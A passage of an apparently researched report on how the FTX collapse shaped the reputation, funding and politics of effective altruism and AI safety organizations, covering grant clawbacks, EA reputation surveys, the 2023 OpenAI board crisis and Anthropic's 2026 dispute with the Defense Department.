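*Existential alarms about AI and longtermism*, a June 2023 post on Freethought Blogs, made the same link more cautiously. The writer said that warnings about AI and extinction "reminded me of" longtermism, then introduced Bankman-Fried as one of its big supporters.

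### Advisers in Washington and London

By the autumn of 2023, reporters were asking who paid the people advising governments. In September, Politico published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". The headline used "doomers", a favorite accelerationist insult, for people influencing the British prime minister.

In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had such a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had helped draw up plans to license AI, had one who came directly from OpenAI.

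Critics quoted in Politico feared that these advisers would draw Congress toward distant risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Gebru had made the same objection about research. Lazzaro added that Open Philanthropy was exerting its influence "covertly", although a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for fellows in government. She also compared the program with the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

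Her account does not mention FTX. Bankman-Fried was on trial that month, so she could easily have brought him in, but she did not need to because the money in her story came from a different billionaire. That money was also well documented. A later Washington Examiner report, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, traced the first $2.9 million in funding for the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows, to Open Philanthropy.

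A funding record like this shows who had an opportunity to influence policy, but not whether the advice was bad or whether the fellows held their views because of the money. The White House adviser David Sacks went further in 2025, when he accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global campaign of fear about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he cited polls in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many causes, and a foundation's grants are not an obvious one.

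### From the verdict to the OpenAI crisis

The New Statesman reissued McBain's essay, one of the more thorough accounts of Bankman-Fried's ties to EA, on November 3, 2023, the day after a jury convicted him. McBain traced $36.5 million in Future Fund grants to organizations under Effective Ventures UK, at least four of which MacAskill had co-founded. She also described messages in which MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

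The essay is weaker when it discusses EA as a "cult". McBain quoted Gebru calling EA a "dangerous cult" and repeated Gebru's statement that people had written to her about workshops that explored murder and mail bombs as ways to stop AI research. That is a very serious allegation to report thirdhand from unnamed people. McBain was careful about the fraud itself, and wrote that nobody had suggested senior effective altruists knew of it.

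She also recounted two scandals from early 2023 that were unrelated to cryptocurrency and would have hurt EA's reputation even if FTX had stayed solvent. A racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s resurfaced, and Time published allegations of widespread sexual harassment in the EA community.

On November 17, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Three days later, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, opened with the coincidence that two startups led by men named Sam had imploded in successive Novembers. He called the two men "wildly different" but thought their companies shared a link to EA.

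Two of the four directors who removed Altman did have ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Roberts reported that Tasha McCauley also had ties to the movement. He was unsure about Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, but wrote that Sutskever "certainly seems to have a penchant for cult-like behavior". He cited a report in The Atlantic that Sutskever had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and had burned a wooden effigy of a misaligned AI. Neither act is evidence of membership in EA. Roberts did not claim any EA tie for the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo.

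The board said it had fired Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications". It explained so little else that others supplied their own motive. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism outright in an opinion article for The Information.

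According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that Altman had not warned the board before releasing ChatGPT, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last complaint would especially worry someone from EA, but any director might object to all three. Her account makes it hard to treat the firing as simply an EA plot, though her background may have made her take the safety complaint more seriously.

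FTX may have mattered inside OpenAI before the firing. The Wall Street Journal reported that unease about EA had affected the company and its board in recent months, particularly after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and that some of it centered on Toner. It also reported that executives had discussed in an internal channel how OpenAI needed to shed its associations with EA. If so, the fraud had given people at OpenAI a reason to distrust Toner, who had no part in it. But the conflict had at least one other cause, since Altman was also annoyed with Toner for co-writing a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety.

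Altman returned within days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Some effective altruists thought the episode might hurt their reputation as badly as FTX had, according to Torres.

### Profiles of e/acc and a plague on both houses

Reporters covered the OpenAI crisis as a simple story about two camps, and in December 2023 they introduced the second, e/acc, to the public. The Free Press described the struggle as an ideological contest between EA and e/acc, and quoted a source who claimed that nearly all of the 770 employees threatening to resign were accelerationists at heart. Those employees also had a financial motive, since they had jobs and valuable shares to protect. Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos that month, and he then announced $14.1 million in funding for his own company.

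The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had followed e/acc for about a year and at first dismissed it as a fringe novelty. His profile, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *The Automation Race*, opens in early November, days after the FTX verdict, at a San Francisco nightclub where hundreds of people danced under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". Roose attributed the movement's growth to the AI boom and to supporters such as Andreessen. Neither the reprinted profile nor The Free Press mentions FTX, which shows that a journalist could by then explain the quarrel entirely through AI.

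In Citation Needed, Molly White used Bankman-Fried in a critique of both effective altruism (EA) and effective accelerationism (e/acc), arguing that each lets people justify almost anything they already want to do. An effective altruist could defend working for a weapons maker, or even "massive fraud", as a way to earn money for good causes, and an accelerationist could defend any product on the grounds that progress will save lives. She argued that both also assume AGI is near, which draws attention away from underpaid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' lost rights. She suspected that this distraction suited the people who stood to get rich.

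White was too quick to say that Bankman-Fried never seemed to donate much. The Future Fund did make grants, though a good part of his fortune belonged to his customers. She was fairer to the rest of the movement, acknowledging that some effective altruists give away a large share of their income and live modestly. She also noted that most people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. The story of two camps left these people out.

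## What happened to AI safety organizations and their use of the EA name

### Grants lost, returned and demanded back

FTX's bankruptcy first left AI safety groups short of money, because the Future Fund could no longer keep all its promises. *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns* (2022) reported that the fund expected to break many of them. AI safety probably lost well under $30 million in promised grants, since the fund had set aside only that much for the field and had already paid out part of it. The field lost more in grants the fund would have made in later years. If the fund had kept giving $100 million a year, its minimum for 2022, and AI had kept its 15 percent share, the field would have received another $15 million annually, though some of that might have been customers' money.

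The bankruptcy estate could claw back grants that groups had already received. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reported that people at several of the funded groups, speaking anonymously, said they feared this.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided within weeks to return its $1.25 million grant. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters would fill the gap. It also said it might reconsider if the customers unexpectedly got everything back. By February 2024, full repayment had become a real possibility, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). ARC returned the grant that year anyway, less its legal and administrative costs.

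ARC acknowledged that the question was harder for groups that had already spent the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and had an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it by the time of the bankruptcy. Lightcone says it offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and that the estate refused without making a counteroffer.

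Effective Ventures repaid much more. Its British and American charities were the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects, so it was central to the movement, though not itself an AI safety group. After Bankman-Fried's conviction, it announced in *EV updates* that it had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. McBain had counted $36.5 million in Future Fund grants to groups under the British charity alone, so some of that money presumably never arrived. The law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures had hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Outsiders largely can't check that finding, because Effective Ventures kept the details private, citing confidentiality and legal privilege.

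On October 25, 2023, the estate also asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to obtain information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The request was not an accusation, but it led to a headline linking FTX with AI safety during Bankman-Fried's trial.

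The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative settled and returned all its FTX money, as it announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds*. *FTX Examiner Report*, an EA Forum post about the official review of the bankruptcy, reports that the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits across all causes without suing any of them. The estate's lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it recovered. A commenter on *habryka's quick takes*, another forum thread, found similar reasoning in the court papers on Effective Ventures' American charity. But the post on the examiner's report mentions many people who got clawback letters despite receiving less than $50,000. Regranting had spread FTX's money among students and independent researchers, so they worried about legal action too.

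The FTX estate recovered far more from its Anthropic stake than from the nonprofits. FTX had paid $500 million for the stake, which later stood at about 8 percent. In March 2024 the estate arranged to sell $884 million of the shares, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, and it later sold the remaining 15 million shares for more than $452 million. Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale* put the total proceeds at about $1.3 billion, which is about 19 times what the nonprofits had returned. Axios listed the stake, rising cryptocurrency prices and the work of reconstructing FTX's records among the reasons customers might be repaid.

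### What the public and students thought

No comparable accounts exist for reputation. The available surveys asked about effective altruism rather than AI safety, and most came from Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the movement. They can show whether FTX damaged the EA name, but they give only indirect evidence about the reputation of AI safety researchers who never used it.

Few Americans knew the EA name before FTX collapsed in November 2022. That April, Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 American adults. It asked them to pick the terms they had heard of from a list, and asked those who picked "effective altruism" to explain it in their own words. By a lenient reading of the answers, 6.7 percent had heard of the movement, and by a strict one 2.6 percent, according to *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*.

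*Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* responded to a YouGov poll that had put familiarity at 22 percent. In October 2023, almost a year after the FTX scandal began, about 16 percent of its sample of 1,300 said they knew the term. After checks, the estimate fell to 3 percent, or about 1 percent on a stricter standard. People overclaim in surveys like this, and more than 12 percent said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase Rethink Priorities had made up. An earlier estimate was 2.6 percent, but the drop to 1 percent doesn't show that people forgot about EA, since the samples and checks differed. Still, FTX clearly had not made the movement widely known.

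Americans who knew of both EA and FTX thought less of EA than those who knew only of EA. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Of the 1 to 2 percent who actually knew what EA was, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively. Among those who met the strict standard for knowing EA, people who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who had not. This gap may overstate the harm, because some of the critics may have heard of EA only through the scandal and so had no good opinion to lose.

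*Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) found a less favorable balance among those who met the strict standard, with 51 percent positive and 38 percent negative. The improvement by 2025 was not statistically reliable, which is unsurprising when 1 percent of the sample is only about 56 people. Awareness of FTX fell by three percentage points between the two surveys, to 16 percent.

Students showed little sign of caring about the collapse. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a forum post from June 2023, summarizes campus interviews and surveys from November 2022 to February 2023. Of 233 students who had heard of EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. In May 2023, organizers of university EA groups rated their worry about how their campus saw them at an average of 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and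 both said they had noticed no effect.

A commenter on the post pointed out that these were the wrong questions for detecting damage. A student who had heard of EA in a philosophy class in 2021 and thought worse of it after the fraud would still name the class. Asking people directly whether they had concerns about EA, and what those concerns were, would have been better.

### What members thought and did

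In December 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 1,312 people about the FTX crisis through its annual survey of effective altruists or a separate supplement. Their satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. Thirty-one percent had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders or public figures, and 38 percent were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public, according to *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Only 25 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's principles.

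People who prioritized long-term risks, including AI, were less troubled than people who prioritized global poverty or mental health. They trusted the central organizations more and were less inclined to hide their association with EA. The survey probably missed some of the angriest members, who may already have left, though anger may also have prompted others to respond.

Some of this discontent showed in people's behavior. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) collected publicly available data on the movement's activity. New Giving What We Can pledges to donate part of one's income fell by about 70 percent from 2022 to 2023. The EA newsletter went from gaining 289 subscribers a month to losing 153. Google began listing "effective altruism cult" among the searches related to the movement.

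FTX may not have caused all of these declines. Inflation was high, cryptocurrency donors had become poorer, and Giving What We Can may have skipped its usual January pledge drive. The author replied that the declines began almost exactly when FTX failed, while cryptocurrency prices had started falling a year earlier. That is a good answer for the newsletter and the pledges, but 80,000 Hours, which directs many people toward careers in AI safety, later released figures that showed no large effect. The general decline also didn't last. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a report by the Centre for Effective Altruism, engagement with the centre's programs grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, after two years of decline.

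By the winter of 2023–24, FTX was one of many reasons effective altruists gave for being dissatisfied with their community. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers) reports a survey that asked 398 members why they might be dissatisfied. Of the 304 who gave reasons, 13 percent cited FTX as very important, and 16 percent said the same of too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism. So some people in both effective altruism and AI safety wanted more distance between the two.

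### Policymakers, the extinction statement and the summit

Accelerationists cared most about the opinions of lawmakers, the group whose opinions are least known. The June 2023 post reports claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. It calls this plausible but suggests that effective altruists in policy may overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles, though neither view is based on a survey.

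In May 2023, six months after the FTX bankruptcy, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center had received millions from FTX the year before. Some signatories may not have known that, but the center would have had trouble getting these signatures if FTX had made people unwilling to associate with the field. When the FTX estate began asking about the money that autumn, Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* introduced the center by citing the same comparison to pandemics and nuclear war.

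On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried on the summit's second day.

AI safety gained more official attention in 2023 than ever before, which is evidence against the view that the FTX scandal discredited the field that year. FTX may still have done harm. ChatGPT had made AI a pressing subject for governments, and that could have outweighed considerable damage to the reputation of the people advising them. The company leaders who signed the statement also had their own reasons for wanting to help write the rules.

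### Leaving the movement, or only its name

Lightcone pulled away from the movement more openly than most. In January 2023 it told users of its Berkeley office that the office would close in March. Some 500 to 600 people had visited or worked there since August 2021. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which reproduces the internal messages, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, said his trust in the EA and AI safety community had greatly declined over the past year, "with a substantial boost by the FTX collapse". He was no longer sure that helping the community grow was good for the world.

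Habryka's doubts began before FTX failed. In October 2022 he wrote a long list of them, many about AI. He suspected that much alignment research was really research into making AI more capable, and that talking about the dangers of AGI had made people more eager to build it. After the collapse he added that he was only slightly better at judging the moral character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's. Money may also have contributed, since the office cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, and Lightcone ran out of funds early that year.

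Habryka was distancing himself from the community partly because he believed it had helped start the leading AI companies. He also thought it should probably try to delay AI development, so accelerationists could hardly claim this as a victory.

Effective Ventures broke itself up for more practical reasons. When it announced its settlement, it said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would become independent organizations over the next year or two. It explained that the events of 2022 had made the drawbacks of centralization "much more salient". None of these groups was renouncing effective altruism, but they would no longer share a legal structure in which one project's donor could become a problem for all the others.

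In the survey by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 31 percent of members said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15 percent said they had temporarily stopped promoting it at all. The question didn't cover their reasons, so these changes can't all be attributed to FTX. The survey ran in the weeks after the OpenAI board crisis, which could also have put people off the name.

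In the discussion below the results, Moss thought it entirely possible that scandal had tarnished the term and that people would do better to promote particular causes without it. But he also saw a real disadvantage in replacing one established name with several vaguer ones, such as "high impact careers" or "existential security". Another commenter expected the silence to be temporary, comparing it to cryptocurrency enthusiasts who go quiet when prices are low and start talking again once prices recover.

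AI safety organizations have a fairly strong case for distancing themselves from the EA name because it describes many researchers inaccurately. Many work on making AI systems reliable without holding any opinion on malaria nets or the value of people in the far future. Calling them effective altruists misinforms the public and makes them answer for donors they never chose. Separate organizations can also criticize one another more freely, and one failure is less likely to bring down the rest. Reputation is a weaker reason, at least with the general public, because about 98 percent of Americans do not know the name well enough to think less of an organization for using it.

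An organization that does have close ties to EA, however, takes a risk by playing them down. Journalists and officials are the people most likely to recognize the EA name and most able to look up who funded whom and who is married to whom. If they find the ties, the denial can do more harm than the ties themselves.

### Anthropic and the label in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an EA Forum post whose title echoes the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman, quoted both remarks and argued that they hid a much closer connection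 to the movement.

The critics had evidence. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had helped found Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic that January to work on safety strategy. Anthropic did not announce the appointment, and Fortune (2025) reported it after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. Askell was previously married to MacAskill.

Amodei's full answer was less evasive than the short quotation suggests. In the same article, she compared Anthropic's position to that of people who share parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist similarly wrote on the forum that the company was far closer to EA than almost any other large firm, but far less close than EA organizations. That seems a fair summary, and the company could have given it to Wired. Some forum readers attributed the reticence to FTX. The scandal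 is a plausible reason, but so are the OpenAI crisis and the wish of a company then valued at $60 billion to hire and sell well outside one movement.

Opponents still used the EA name against organizations that avoided it. In February 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's model, Claude. Anthropic would accept all lawful uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose. Common Dreams reported that he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism", and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk.

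The insult relied on an association that FTX had helped make disreputable, but the quarrel was about surveillance and weapons and would have happened without FTX. Other officials attacked Anthropic on similar grounds without using the label. David Sacks had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. His charge closely resembles Andreessen's complaint about Bootleggers. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because it had a "different policy preference" built in, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. Anthropic had already stopped using the EA name, but that could not have satisfied Michael, who objected to the rules the company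 had written for its model.
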